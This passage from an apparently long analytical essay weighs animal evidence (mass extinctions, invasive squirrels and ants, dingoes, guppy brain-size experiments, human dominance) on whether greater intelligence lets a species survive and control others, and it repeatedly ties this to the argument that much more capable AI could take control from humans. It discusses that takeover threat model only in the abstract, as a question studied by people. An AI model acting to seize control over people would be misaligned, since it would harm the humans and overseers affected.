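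Small size helped even organisms without brains survive. *High extinction risk in large foraminifera during past and future mass extinctions* reports that among these single-celled, shelled sea organisms, the groups that died out in this extinction had a median size nearly four times that of the groups that survived. Big animals have bigger brains and were also more likely to die, so a comparison of brain size across the extinction would need to control carefully for body size.

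Differences in the brain may have affected which birds survived the asteroid impact, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Bird Brains Left Other Dinosaurs Behind* (2021). Christopher Torres and colleagues studied the skull of *Ichthyornis*, an early bird that lived before the impact, and found that its brain was shaped more like a dinosaur's than a living bird's. But the researchers had skulls from only two ancient bird species, according to Popular Science's *How bird brains thrived during a mass extinction*. Torres says small bodies and beaks may also have helped, though the team had too little information to tell whether body size did. All living birds descend from the survivors, so any trait the survivors shared could look like the reason they survived.

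The fossil evidence is better for mammals. For *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues scanned 34 skulls from the period after the asteroid impact and combined the scans with earlier data. Placental mammals, the group that includes humans, dogs and whales, grew much larger in the first ten million years of that period. Their brains grew more slowly than their bodies, so relative brain size fell. It began to rise about 56 million years ago, mainly through growth in the neocortex and in a region that helps to control eye movements.

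This was probably because the dinosaurs' extinction left so many resources unused. A mammal could succeed by growing bigger and eating what no other animal was eating, much like the gut bacteria that established themselves on a food no other bacteria ate. Brains grew once ecosystems had filled up again and competition was stronger, and predators evolved larger brains for their body size than their prey. The groups that had dominated the recovery kept smaller brains and eventually died out, while the larger-brained ancestors of today's horses, whales and primates spread.

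The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) goes further, saying that large brains would probably have harmed early placental mammals just after the impact because they needed so much energy. That is plausible but untested. Bertrand and colleagues compared average relative brain size before and after the extinction. They did not compare survivors with the mammals that died out, so their data show only that mammals could flourish afterwards without relatively larger brains. The later decline of the smaller-brained groups does not prove that brain size was the cause, since their successors also differed from them in other ways.

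### Does the long record count against intelligence?

Klotz argues that intelligence may turn out to do a species more harm than good. He points out that the longest-lived lineages on Earth have nothing like general intelligence, and that mass extinctions have not spared the cleverer species. He concedes that *Homo sapiens*, at 300,000 years old, has not existed long enough to settle the question.

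His best-known comparison is unfair to humans because it compares the age of a whole lineage with the age of one species. The 450 million years he gives for horseshoe crabs covers "*Limulus* and related genera", whereas the 300,000 years covers only our species. Mammals as a lineage go back more than 200 million years, so if we compare lineage with lineage, the ratio is about two to one, not his 1,500 to one. Even that depends on where one starts counting, because horseshoe crabs and humans share a common ancestor and have equally long lines of descent. Horseshoe crabs have changed shape much less, but that does not mean they have survived longer.

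The lineages he names also all survived. Bacteria, sharks and crocodilians show that a group can last without general intelligence, but to find out whether intelligence helps, we also have to count the unintelligent groups that died out, such as the trilobites. The carnivore study followed both surviving and extinct lineages over 40 million years and found that larger brains helped.

Klotz's argument from mass extinctions depends on the absence of brain size from palaeontologists' lists of what helped species survive the asteroid, which he finds "telling". But a trait can appear on such a list only if someone has tested it, and well-preserved skulls from that time are very rare. Much of the general research on mass extinctions uses shelled sea animals, for which relative brain size is not available. Klotz's examples of complex animals that died out include ammonites, but he picks them for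 how they controlled their buoyancy, which is not a cognitive ability.

He has better support for his claim that no known mass extinction provides good evidence for a benefit of intelligence. He also concedes that no animal has ever been intelligent enough to see an asteroid coming and do something about it. Cognitive capacity may therefore help far more above some threshold, but the fossil record cannot test this.

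Klotz's other main argument is that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only 10,000 more to build nuclear weapons. He thinks other intelligent beings would probably follow a similar course. This prediction is based on one species that has not died out, so it is weak evidence about intelligence in general. Even if he is right, this is little reassurance about AI, because a species can control others for a long time before it destroys itself. Klotz himself treats his argument as a reason for caution about building general AI, even if its goals match human ones.

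### Which threats a larger brain helps against

Cognitive capacity seems to help mainly when an animal can do something about the threat. When people clear a forest, a flexible bird can look for food in gardens or plantations. Ancient carnivores probably faced many problems of this kind, as prey moved or the climate slowly changed. If the forest disappears altogether, or hunters kill adults faster than the survivors can breed, changing behaviour may not help. A species then lasts longer if it reproduces quickly or has a large range.

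Hunting does not fit this explanation perfectly. It seems to cancel any advantage of large brains in living mammals, yet larger-brained species did better when humans first spread across the world with spears. Climate change may account for some of that earlier advantage. Animals may also have been able to learn to avoid a person with a spear, but not rifles, snares and roads. If so, intelligence helps prey only when the hunter's advantage over them is small. Nobody has tested this directly. Modern mammals also descend from those that survived the first human hunters, so the species least able to cope may already be gone.

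These findings offer at most modest support for the general claim that cognitive capacity wins control. Larger brains have often helped animals persist, but body size, range and breeding speed frequently mattered more. The evidence better fits a narrower part of the takeover argument. Primates are cleverer than most other animals, but this has done little to protect them from humans, who are cleverer still. Humans would be in a similar position if AI systems became much more capable than people. However, humanity is the more capable party in all the modern cases, so statistically they are again close to a single example. People also have options that apes lack, such as noticing the danger early and deciding not to build the systems.

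Some large mammals are now recovering from earlier losses because people protect them. Abelson suggests that this partly explains why brain size is less closely linked to endangerment in large species, since those that people did not wipe out in North America often have legal protection. These animals may persist for a long time, but that depends on what people decide.

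## Does the more intelligent species win in competition?

Competition between species is the animal evidence closest to the takeover argument, because displacement is the nearest thing to control that biologists regularly measure. It is also the most limited evidence. Researchers have tested how brain size or innovation relates to establishment and extinction risk across hundreds or thousands of species, but nobody seems to have tested on that scale whether larger-brained species displace smaller-brained ones. Most of the evidence comes from single cases in which two species, or groups of species, met and one declined.

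Studies of alien birds come closest to a broad test of this question. *Identifying the factors that determine the severity and type* compares the traits of 113 alien bird species with the harm they do, correcting for shared ancestry. Species with large alien ranges and broad habitats did the most severe harm. Relative brain size was associated with harm through predation, which is not competition. *Comparing determinants of alien bird impacts across two continents* (Evans, Kumschick and colleagues, 2014) found that habitat generalism was the only trait consistently correlated with harm in both Europe and Australia.

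About two-thirds of the alien birds that three other assessments ranked as most damaging have large brains for their size. However, larger-brained birds are more likely to establish themselves, so they would be common among the harmful species even if brain size did not increase harm.

*The Native Ant Lasius niger Can Limit the Access to Resources* distinguishes two ways species can compete. In exploitation competition, one species finds and uses up a resource before the other can. In interference competition, one species keeps the other away from the resource by attacking it or holding a territory. Cognitive capacity could help with both, but it is easier to see how it would help an animal find food than help a small animal beat a big one.

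### Grey and red squirrels

British landowners began releasing North American grey squirrels on their estates in 1876. Native red squirrels have since disappeared from most of the places greys have reached in Britain, Ireland and northern Italy. This is one of the best-documented displacements of a native mammal, and one of the few in which researchers have tested both species on the same problems.

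Chow, Lurz and Lea (2018), in *A battle of wits?*, gave wild squirrels two devices containing hazelnuts. The easy one was a box with four wells under hinged lids. The difficult one was a transparent box with levers running through it, some of which held a nut near one end. To make the nut drop, a squirrel had to push the end near the nut or pull the far end, the opposite of what it would naturally try.

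| Task | Grey squirrels | Red squirrels |
|---|---|---|
| Easy box, solved on first visit | 13 of 14 | 9 of 18 |
| Easy box, solved eventually | 14 of 14 | 18 of 18 |
| Lever box, solved on first visit | 14 of 22 | 6 of 21 |
| Lever box, solved eventually | 20 of 22 | 13 of 21 |

The grey squirrels did better overall, but among the squirrels that solved the lever box at least 40 times, the reds were faster and switched tactics more readily after a failure. This comparison somewhat favours the reds, because it includes only a third of them (seven animals) but half of the greys (eleven). The reds that never mastered the lever box rarely switched from an ineffective tactic to an effective one.

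A bigger problem is that the greys all lived on or near a university campus in Devon and the reds on the Scottish island of Arran. The team matched the sites as well as it could, but with one population per species, any effect of living in Devon instead of Arran would look like a difference between the species. The team could not test both species in the same wood, because once greys arrive, either the reds decline or people remove the greys. In later tests, greys in their native range performed about as well as those in Britain on most measures, so the species probably already had its problem-solving ability when it arrived in Britain.

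So the cleverer species probably did win, but it is much less clear that it won because it was cleverer, since greys have several other advantages. *Interactions between native and invasive species* (2023), a review of more than 100 publications, describes them. Greys weigh about twice as much as reds, roughly 600 g against 290 g, and put on more fat before winter in deciduous woods. They also cope better with the tannins in acorns. Captive greys thrived on a diet of acorns, while several reds on the same diet died.

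Grey squirrels rarely attack red squirrels, and reds don't avoid greys any more than they avoid one another. They compete mainly for food. In an Italian wood without greys, reds recovered an estimated 99.8% of the energy in the seeds they had buried. In a wood with greys, they recovered 66%, partly because the greys dug up their stores. Adult reds survived equally well in both kinds of wood, but fewer young joined the population where there were greys. In northern England, the recruitment rate was 13% where greys were present and 50% where they were absent. With so few young to replace them, the red population shrinks as adults die.

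Cognition could play a part here. In a small experiment, greys remembered the location of buried food longer than reds did. But greys depend more on buried food, so this may be a specialised skill. They can also find other squirrels' stores by smell. Nobody has shown that the greys best at solving problems take the most food from reds. Chow and colleagues conclude only that differences in flexibility "could play a part".

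Disease also helps grey squirrels replace reds. Most greys carry the squirrelpox virus without falling ill, but only about 8% of exposed reds survive an outbreak. Models cited in *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* suggest that greys replace reds up to 25 times faster when they carry the virus. Greys also replace reds in Italy, where nobody has found the virus, so it isn't essential. But the greys' immune systems seem to account for much of the speed of the replacement in Britain.

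The best evidence against a decisive role for cognition comes from Ireland, where red squirrels are regaining ground from greys. The pine marten, a tree-climbing relative of the weasel, has returned to much of the island after a long absence. Between 2007 and 2019 its range grew by 205%, the greys' range shrank by 41% and the reds' range grew by 51%. Twining and colleagues argue that martens kill more greys because greys did not evolve alongside them and don't know how to avoid them. The greys had presumably not become any worse at solving problems, yet one more predator was enough to change which squirrel won. The greys' flexibility did not prevent their decline, although flexibility is supposed to help animals with unfamiliar dangers.

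### Other invaders and the natives they meet

Szabo and colleagues describe a comparison from Australia in which introduced common mynas opened food containers faster than native noisy miners and tried a wider range of movements. Yet despite their poor results with the containers, noisy miners outcompete other small birds when they occur in large numbers.

Two experiments tested how long crayfish remember danger, using two pairs of invasive and native species. Researchers exposed the crayfish to the smell of goldfish together with chemicals from a crushed crayfish, then recorded how long they kept treating the goldfish smell as a threat. After two hours of exposure, the invasive *Orconectes rusticus* responded for about four weeks and its native competitor for one. After 24 hours of exposure, the native species also responded for four weeks. In the other pair, the invader still responded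 after three weeks if it had received the longer exposure, while the native had stopped after two weeks.

These pairs suggest that successful invaders often learn or solve problems better than the natives they compete with, but there are few pairs. If cognition had nothing to do with invasion, the invader would still do better in about half of comparisons. Researchers also tend to choose notorious invaders, and seldom test clever species that arrived somewhere and failed.

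A study of lizards is more informative about how an advantage might work. When Damas Moreira (2022) put invasive Italian wall lizards together with a native relative, the invaders used resources more efficiently. They were not more aggressive, although the study had expected them to be. The invaders can also learn from watching other lizards, including those of another species. This fits the idea that cognition helps more in exploiting resources than in fighting, but the invaders were also bolder, and boldness alone might get a lizard to the food first.

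### Fights over food

Interference is easiest to watch at a bird feeder, where one bird often drives another off its perch. In *Fighting over food unites the birds of North America*, Miller, Bonter and colleagues (2017) ranked 136 species using volunteers' reports of such encounters. The reports covered 7,685 encounters, according to Indiana Public Media's *Pecking order at the bird feeder*. A computer program gave each species a single score for competitive ability, which let the researchers compare even species that never meet. All About Birds' *When 136 Bird Species Show Up at a Feeder, Which One Wins?* gives the highest score as 66.93, for the wild turkey, and the lowest as −24.46, for the Eurasian tree sparrow.

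In the dominance ranking reported by Miller and colleagues, larger birds generally beat smaller ones. Turkeys ranked at the top even though they rarely innovate. This is some evidence against the idea that intelligence decides contests. Woodpeckers, warblers and orioles ranked higher than their weight would predict, while doves, buntings and grosbeaks ranked lower. Circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were rare.

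Martin and Ghalambor (2014), in *When David Beats Goliath*, examined the effect of weight in a larger dataset of 23,362 aggressive encounters between 246 pairs of bird species. The birds included vultures at carcasses, hummingbirds at flowers and antbirds catching insects that flee from army ants. The heavier species won most of the encounters in 201 pairs, or 82%.

The rule that larger species dominate smaller ones worked best for close relatives. The smaller species was dominant in only two of 27 pairs from the same genus, but in 18 of 62 pairs from different families. Martin and Ghalambor think this is because lineages that separated long ago have had more time to evolve traits that make up for small size. Most of their examples are physical, such as strong talons and rapid acceleration in flight, but they also include new ways of fighting. Some larger birds lost because they had specialised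 in something else, such as climbing tree trunks or migrating.

Cognition could still play a smaller role. Researchers could test this by checking whether relative brain size predicts rank after controlling for body mass. The exceptions at the feeder hint that it might. Woodpeckers have large brains for their size and rank higher than their weight predicts, while doves have small brains and rank lower. But woodpeckers also have bills built for hammering wood. Leighton, Lamour and colleagues (2022), in *Both morphological and behavioral traits predict interspecific social dominance in birds*, found that longer-billed species rank higher among birds of the same weight, so the test would also have to control for bills.

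Learning does seem to affect these contests. Bird species at feeders that share more habitat follow the dominance hierarchy more closely and are less aggressive to each other, probably because birds learn which opponents to avoid. This spares the weaker bird an injury but doesn't help it win the perch. Losing the perch doesn't mean a species has been displaced, since many small species that lose most of their fights remain common.

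### Dingoes and thylacines

People brought dingoes to Australia about 3,500 years ago. The largest land predator there was the thylacine, a striped marsupial shaped like a dog. The thylacine and the Tasmanian devil, a smaller marsupial predator, soon vanished from the mainland. The youngest reliable mainland remains are about 3,290 years old for the thylacine and 3,245 for the devil, according to *New dates on dingo bones from Madura Cave provide oldest firm evidence*. Both species survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached.

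Dingoes probably had larger brains than thylacines, but researchers who have tried to explain the thylacines' extinction have mostly considered other causes, including differences in body size. Sceptics had argued that dingoes were unlikely to have killed thylacines, because Tasmanian thylacines were considerably larger than dingoes. In *Could Direct Killing by Larger Dingoes Have Caused the Extinction*, Letnic, Fillios and Crowther (2012) compared the bones of 21 dingoes and 24 thylacines from Western Australia and found that the dingoes were heavier on average. The largest thylacines, presumably males, were about the size of a dingo, but some adults, presumably females, were less than half that size.

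That would have been dangerous for the species, because the number of young depends mainly on the number of females. Dingoes also often hunt in packs, and there is little evidence that thylacines did. The weight estimates are somewhat uncertain, since Letnic and colleagues had to use formulas developed for placental carnivores. In the one region where they could compare skulls, the two species' skulls did not differ significantly in length.

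People are the other main suspected cause of the thylacine's extinction on the mainland. The human population there grew at around the same time, and its hunting technology changed. Tasmania had no dingoes, but it also saw much less of either human change, so the thylacine's survival there fits both explanations and Tasmania is not a good natural experiment for the effect of dingoes. *Distinctive diets of eutherian predators in Australia* adds a shift in climate as another possible cause.

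Here too the cleverer animal probably won, but there is no good evidence that it won because it was cleverer. Cognition is most likely to have mattered through pack hunting, which requires coordination, but several small-brained thylacines hunting together might also have beaten a lone dingo.

### When the Americas met

South America was an island continent for most of the last 66 million years, and its mammals evolved separately from those of North America. The Isthmus of Panama joined the two continents about three million years ago, and animals crossed in both directions. More than half of the mammal genera in South America today descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of those in North America have southern ancestors, according to *In the Wake of Invasion*.

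In the 1970s the psychologist Harry Jerison argued that the northern mammals won because they had larger brains. In his account, northern predators and hoofed prey had pushed each other towards larger brains over millions of years, while the isolated southern mammals had fallen behind. The palaeontologist Leonard Radinsky later studied casts of the inside of fossil skulls and reported that southern hoofed mammals had brains broadly similar in relative size to those of northern ones from the same periods. If he was right, there was hardly any difference in brain size to explain the outcome.

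Even if the difference in brain size is real, other factors could explain the outcome. *In the Wake of Invasion* mentions differences in land area, available habitat and the range of animals that could migrate from each continent. The count of genera is also a poor measure of displacement. It includes genera that evolved in South America after their ancestors arrived, so a few northern rodents that diversified quickly could raise the northern share without displacing any southern species. Some small-brained southern animals also did well in the north. Ground sloths arrived there about nine million years ago, long before the land bridge formed, and their descendants survived until the end of the last ice age.

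The sparassodonts, South American predators related to marsupials, are the best candidates for displacement. Some looked like foxes and others like sabre-toothed cats. They died out at roughly the time that placental carnivores arrived from the north, and for decades this was a textbook example of competition. But *No evidence for niche competition* found no sign that competition for the same niche ended the South American sabre-tooths. The climate was also changing, and *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* treats climate change as a trigger for the exchange. The same change could have opened a route for northern animals and harmed southern ones, in which case arrivals and extinctions would coincide even if the two groups never competed.

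### Argentine ants

Argentine ants show that a species can displace others without any known cognitive advantage. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* describes how these South American ants have settled on six continents, largely through human trade. *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems* reports that the number of native ants can fall by more than 90% in invaded areas.

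Argentine ants are not especially good fighters. *Do Dominant Native Ants Outcompete the Invasive Argentine Ant* reports laboratory tests in which two native species from southern Portugal were more aggressive and survived more often in one-on-one fights. Both native species are larger, so body size may again explain part of the result.

*Verification of Argentine ant defensive compounds and their behavioral effects* names two features of colony organisation as likely reasons for the Argentine ant's success as an invader around the world. Most ants attack members of other colonies of their own species, but Argentine ants from nests far apart mix freely and form huge supercolonies. Each colony also has many queens, so it grows fast.

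A simple model of combat, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, shows why numbers can outweigh individual strength. Suppose that I invaders fight N natives in the open, where everyone can reach an enemy. Each side loses fighters at a rate equal to the number of its opponents times their individual effectiveness, which is i for an invader and n for a native. The invaders then win if

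i × I² > n × N²

Numbers are squared because a larger force both does more damage and takes longer to destroy. If each native is four times as effective as an invader, the invaders need only slightly more than twice as many ants to win. In a narrow tunnel, where ants must fight one at a time, the invaders would need more than four times as many.

The more numerous species doesn't always win, however. The Portuguese experiments also pitted whole colonies against each other, and the native species were still strong competitors. They may keep Argentine ants out of some orchards. Fighting isn't the only useful ability, either. Among the four invasive species in *Discovery–dominance trade-off among widespread invasive ant species*, the best fighters were the slowest to discover food, though four species are too few to establish a general rule.

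All ants have tiny brains, so these contests provide little evidence about what happens when a clever species meets a much less clever one. But they do count against the claim that displacement requires superior intelligence. They also suggest that cooperation should be considered separately from intelligence. Argentine ants cooperate on a vast scale because they treat ants from distant nests as members of their own colony, and no individual ant has to understand the benefits.

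### Why wide gaps are rare

Species that compete for the same resources are often closely related or have evolved to live in similar ways, so they tend to have fairly similar cognitive abilities. Grey and red squirrels' performance on the harder task overlapped so much that some reds beat most greys. Neanderthals and modern humans had brains of about the same size. When rivals are nearly equal in intelligence, a difference in weight, diet or immunity can easily decide the outcome.

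The takeover argument is about an intelligence gap that could become much wider. Outside of encounters with humans, there are very few examples of such a wide gap in nature, and the animals on either side of one seldom compete for long, or at all. The decline of Africa's large carnivores as hominin brains grew may be the best exception, but even that is hard to attribute to brains alone.

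## What larger brains cost and when they pay

Most animal species get by with small brains, and biologists usually explain this by the energy that larger brains need. An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. A larger brain could therefore be useful to a species and still not be worth the extra energy, so the rarity of high intelligence in animals is poor evidence that it brings no advantage. Whether AI systems face a comparable constraint is a separate question.

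In addition to their energy demands, large brains take a long time to mature, as González-Lagos, Sol and Reader (2010) point out in *Large-brained mammals live longer*. Slow development delays an animal's first breeding and raises the risk that its young will die before they can breed.

An animal might fuel a larger brain by eating more or by using less energy elsewhere in its body. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello and a colleague proposed in 1995 that human ancestors saved energy by evolving a smaller gut, another organ that uses a lot of energy. Comparisons among primates do not support a trade-off between gut and brain, according to Wilcox's *Expensive Organs*, but an experiment on fish does.

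### Breeding for brains

Comparing species cannot easily show that large brains cause slow breeding, because slow-breeding species might be the only ones that can sustain large brains. Selection experiments can show cause. To create the large- and small-brained guppies described earlier, Alexander Kotrschal's team bred 75 pairs, then dissected the parents to measure their brains. The team bred one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and another from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest. They did this with three independent stocks, so that a chance difference in one would not decide the result. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation, the large-brained fish had about 12% more neurons than the small-brained ones.

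The larger brains brought some cognitive benefits. Large-brained females did better in a test of numerical learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended this result against Healy and Rowe's doubts in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But brain size did not predict how the fish learned in a test that repeatedly switched which choice brought food.

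The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and 19% fewer offspring. They grew more slowly when young and had a weaker innate immune response, the body's first defence against infection.

*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the benefits could make up for such costs. The researchers put 800 guppies, half of them large-brained, in each of six artificial streams. Hardly any fish died during the first six weeks, without a predator. The researchers then added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild. The table gives the share of guppies still alive 13 weeks later.

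| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males | 38.3% | 40.0% |

The difference in survival was statistically significant among females but not among males. Large-brained males are also more colourful, which may have made them easier for the cichlid to spot. The team raised this possibility before the experiment, so it was not invented to explain the result, but nobody has tested it separately. The large-brained females probably survived by making better decisions, but the team did not systematically watch the cichlids hunt, so this is not certain.

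The advantage reversed when the researchers removed the danger. In *Large brains, short life* (2019), guppies from the same lines lived alone in tanks with nearly as much food as they could eat. The large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average, and the small-brained fish lived 1,274. Kotrschal and his co-authors suspect that a larger brain leaves less energy for repairing the rest of the body. Few fish would live long enough for the shorter lifespan to matter in a stream where half die within three months.

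The evidence from insects is similar but less consistent. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported in 2003 that the larvae of fruit flies bred for better learning competed less well for scarce food. Burger, Kolß and colleagues reported in *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) that flies from lines selected for long life learned almost 40% less well early in life than ordinary flies, although the gap disappeared with age. Flies that had adapted to poor food over many generations also learned less well, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008).

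In a parasitic wasp, by contrast, selection for fast learning had no measurable effect on lifespan or the number of eggs. *What are the costs of learning?* infers at most a small disadvantage, because the wasps' learning gradually fell back towards its original level once the researchers stopped selecting for it. Guppies can also evolve a larger telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain, with no reported reduction in gut size or number of offspring, according to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*. The drawbacks of better cognition evidently depend on the species and on which part of the brain grows. Aiello told National Geographic that she wanted to see similar experiments on mammals such as mice before extending the guppy result to other animals.

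### Clever great tits

Animals with greater cognitive ability might also be weaker competitors. Cole and Quinn (2012), in *Personality and problem-solving performance explain competitive ability in the wild*, tested great tits on a problem in captivity, then released them and watched them compete at feeders that admitted few birds at a time. The good problem-solvers tended to be poor competitors. On its own, this result suggests that cleverness comes at the expense of fighting ability.

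A later experiment suggests a different explanation. In *Do personality and innovativeness influence competitive ability?* (2017), researchers scored wild-caught great tits on a lever-pulling task and set them against each other in pairs. The scores did not predict which bird won, so the experiment did not reproduce the 2012 link. But when the researchers gave each pair a new problem, food on a string, the weaker competitor was more likely to start pulling. Birds that lose the easy food may innovate because they have to. If so, cleverness need not make a bird a worse competitor, and a high innovation rate can partly result from losing contests over food.

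Problem-solving also has mixed effects on breeding. Cole, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive ability influences reproductive life history variation in the wild*, tested 468 wild great tits on a problem-solving task and followed those that went on to nest. Females that had solved the problem laid more eggs, but solvers deserted their nests more often. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so there was little or no net selection for problem-solving. The desertions may have been a reaction to people handling the birds, in which case solvers would desert less often at undisturbed nests.

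*The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer after release into the wild. This is a correlation, and it concerns only one kind of learning. Still, an animal that readily gives up an old habit could do worse wherever the old habit was the right one.

### Fewer animals in the same space

Larger brains could lower population density by increasing how much food each animal needs, or raise it by helping animals find food that others miss. González-Suárez, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2021), in *The role of brain size on mammalian population densities*, tested these predictions in 656 species of land mammals, excluding bats. After accounting for body mass, diet and shared ancestry, they found that species with larger brains live at lower densities. This suggests that, on average, the extra demand for food outweighs any gain in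 finding it.

The pattern was clear in primates and carnivores but uncertain in rodents, hoofed mammals and marsupials. Even in primates and carnivores, models that replaced brain mass with body mass fitted about as well, so part of the apparent brain effect could be an effect of overall size. Brain mass varies less than body mass during adult life, so it might be a more accurate measure of a species' size. González-Suárez and colleagues checked this and concluded that it could not account for their whole result.

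Energy may not be the only reason for the lower densities. Large-brained mammals often live in close-knit groups, which can defend more land than they need for food. Whatever the cause, the result counts against a general link between cognitive capacity and abundance, although humans are an exception.

### The cognitive buffer hypothesis in full

The full version of the cognitive buffer hypothesis also explains how large brains could evolve despite their disadvantages. A large-brained animal breeds late and raises few young at a time, but it can work out responses to problems that are new to it or unusually complex. This makes it less likely to die in any given year, so it breeds over more years. Natural selection favours the larger brain if the extra years more than make up for the late start and the smaller families.

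The hypothesis predicts that large brains will be a net benefit to animals under particular conditions. The animals' surroundings must vary enough that fixed habits sometimes fail, and the animals must face problems that new behaviour can solve. They must also live long enough to use what they learn.

González-Lagos and colleagues tested the prediction about lifespan in 493 mammal species. Species with larger brains for their body size lived longer and could breed for more years, even after they accounted for diet, habitat, metabolism and how much scientists had studied each species. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* reports the same pattern in birds.

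However, the mammal figures are the longest recorded lifespans for each species, and some come from captivity, where keepers protect animals from most of the dangers they would face in the wild. A zoo record is better evidence of how slowly a species ages than of how well it copes with danger. The two are related, because natural selection favours slow ageing in animals that usually escape early death. This could also reconcile these comparisons with the guppies that died young, because a few generations of breeding for larger brains would reveal the immediate disadvantage, while slower ageing might take far longer to evolve.

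The best test of the prediction about variable surroundings comes from Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*. They used a yearly count of North American birds that began in 1966 to estimate how much the populations of 126 species varied from year to year. In places with steady climates, brain size made little difference. Where temperature or rainfall was more variable and harder to predict, the populations of small-brained species fluctuated more, while those of large-brained species stayed relatively steady.

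This is close to what we would expect from a buffer. A general advantage of large-brained birds would not easily explain it, because that advantage should appear in mild climates too. But populations also fluctuate because crowding limits their growth. Fristoe and colleagues could check for this in only 27 species, and the result was of borderline significance. All the traits in their main model together accounted for only about 22% of the differences in stability.

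They also asked whether large brains or variable habitats came first, using 1,288 species that do not migrate. According to Washington University's summary, *Which came first*, birds were no more likely to evolve large brains in variable habitats than in stable ones, but large-brained birds were more likely to move into variable habitats. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) had inferred the opposite order from more than 1,200 species, with brains growing as birds moved into more seasonal regions. The two studies disagree about why large brains evolved, but on either account, large-brained birds do well in variable habitats.

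Birds with small brains can also survive in variable habitats. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* examined birds that stay all year in the far north, where winters are harsh and temperatures unpredictable. Many have large brains and many have small ones, but hardly any fall in between. The small-brained group includes grouse, which eat buds, twigs and conifer needles. This food is easy to find even in deep snow, but digesting it takes a large gut, which uses a lot of energy. The small-brained birds also have large bodies, which help them endure cold and hunger, and they produce many young, so their numbers recover quickly after a bad winter. Almost no small-brained birds that reproduce slowly live in these regions.

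### A worked example

A simple model shows how the same brain can help or harm a population. Let s be the share of adult females that survive a given period, and b the number of new adult females that each one adds in that time. The population then multiplies by

growth = s + b

A larger brain raises survival by an amount u and cuts births by a fraction c, so

growth with a larger brain = s + u + (1 − c) × b

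The larger brain therefore speeds up growth only if

u > c × b

The guppy experiments give rough values for s, u and c. Over 13 weeks with a predator, s was 0.436 for small-brained females, and larger brains added u = 0.066. The loss of offspring gives c = 0.19. The break-even point is therefore b = 0.066 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.35. The experiments did not measure b, so the table uses three values.

| New adult females per female (b) | Growth, small brains | Growth, large brains |
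|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 1.24 | 1.15 |

When few young reach adulthood, both populations shrink, but the large-brained one shrinks a little more slowly. In the middle row, the small-brained population holds steady while the large-brained one loses 4% every 13 weeks. When young fish thrive, the small-brained population grows much faster.

These figures are only an illustration. They combine two separate experiments and assume that the young of both kinds are equally likely to reach adulthood. That assumption favors large-brained fish because they grow more slowly.

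The result also depends on how many deaths the larger brain can prevent. In a population of constant size, births equal deaths, so a larger brain increases growth if it reduces deaths by a larger percentage than it reduces births. The large-brained guppies avoided about 12% of deaths (0.066 out of 0.564) but had 19% fewer births. If they had faced dangers they could handle better and had avoided 30% of deaths, growth in the middle row would be 1.06 instead of 0.96.

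Births matter most when a population has room to expand, which may be one reason mammals evolved bigger bodies before bigger brains after the asteroid impact. This also fits the slow recovery of large-brained mammals from hunting.

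## Why humans came to dominate other species

The drawbacks of a large brain are extreme in humans. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes, and humans take exceptionally long to grow up. *The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) cites figures from hunter-gatherer societies in which men eat more calories than they produce until they are 18 and do not reach their peak output until 32.

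The benefits must have been large too. People spread out of Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. They reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and had almost reached the southern tip of South America by 13,000 years ago. No other land vertebrate has as large a range.

Pinker's explanation emphasises reasoning. Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, whose species evolves defences such as speed, armour or poison. Humans overcome these defences by working out causes and effects, which lets them build traps, plan ambushes and remove toxins from plants. Pinker calls this way of life the "cognitive niche", a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Prey need many generations to evolve a defence against a trick that a hunter can devise in an afternoon. Of all the explanations for human success, this one bears most directly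 on control, because it explains how one species could keep its advantage over so many others at once.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, attribute human dominance to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve over generations until they exceed what one person could invent. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one of the habitats people occupy.

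The other main candidate explanation is large-scale cooperation. Unrelated people trade, hunt and fight together in far larger numbers than apes do, and Argentine ants show that a species can displace its rivals by cooperating, even without much intelligence.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | Clever people can work out how to live in an unfamiliar place, and at least some people understand why their tools work |
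| Cumulative culture | Clever newcomers fail unless they learn from locals, people use techniques they don't understand, and small isolated groups can lose skills |
| Large-scale cooperation | Power grows with the number of people who can act together, even if individuals stay the same |

The explanations overlap. Pinker himself argues that know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable. But the explanations differ on how far intelligence would have taken humans without the other factors, and the takeover argument depends on the answer.

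### Toddlers and apes

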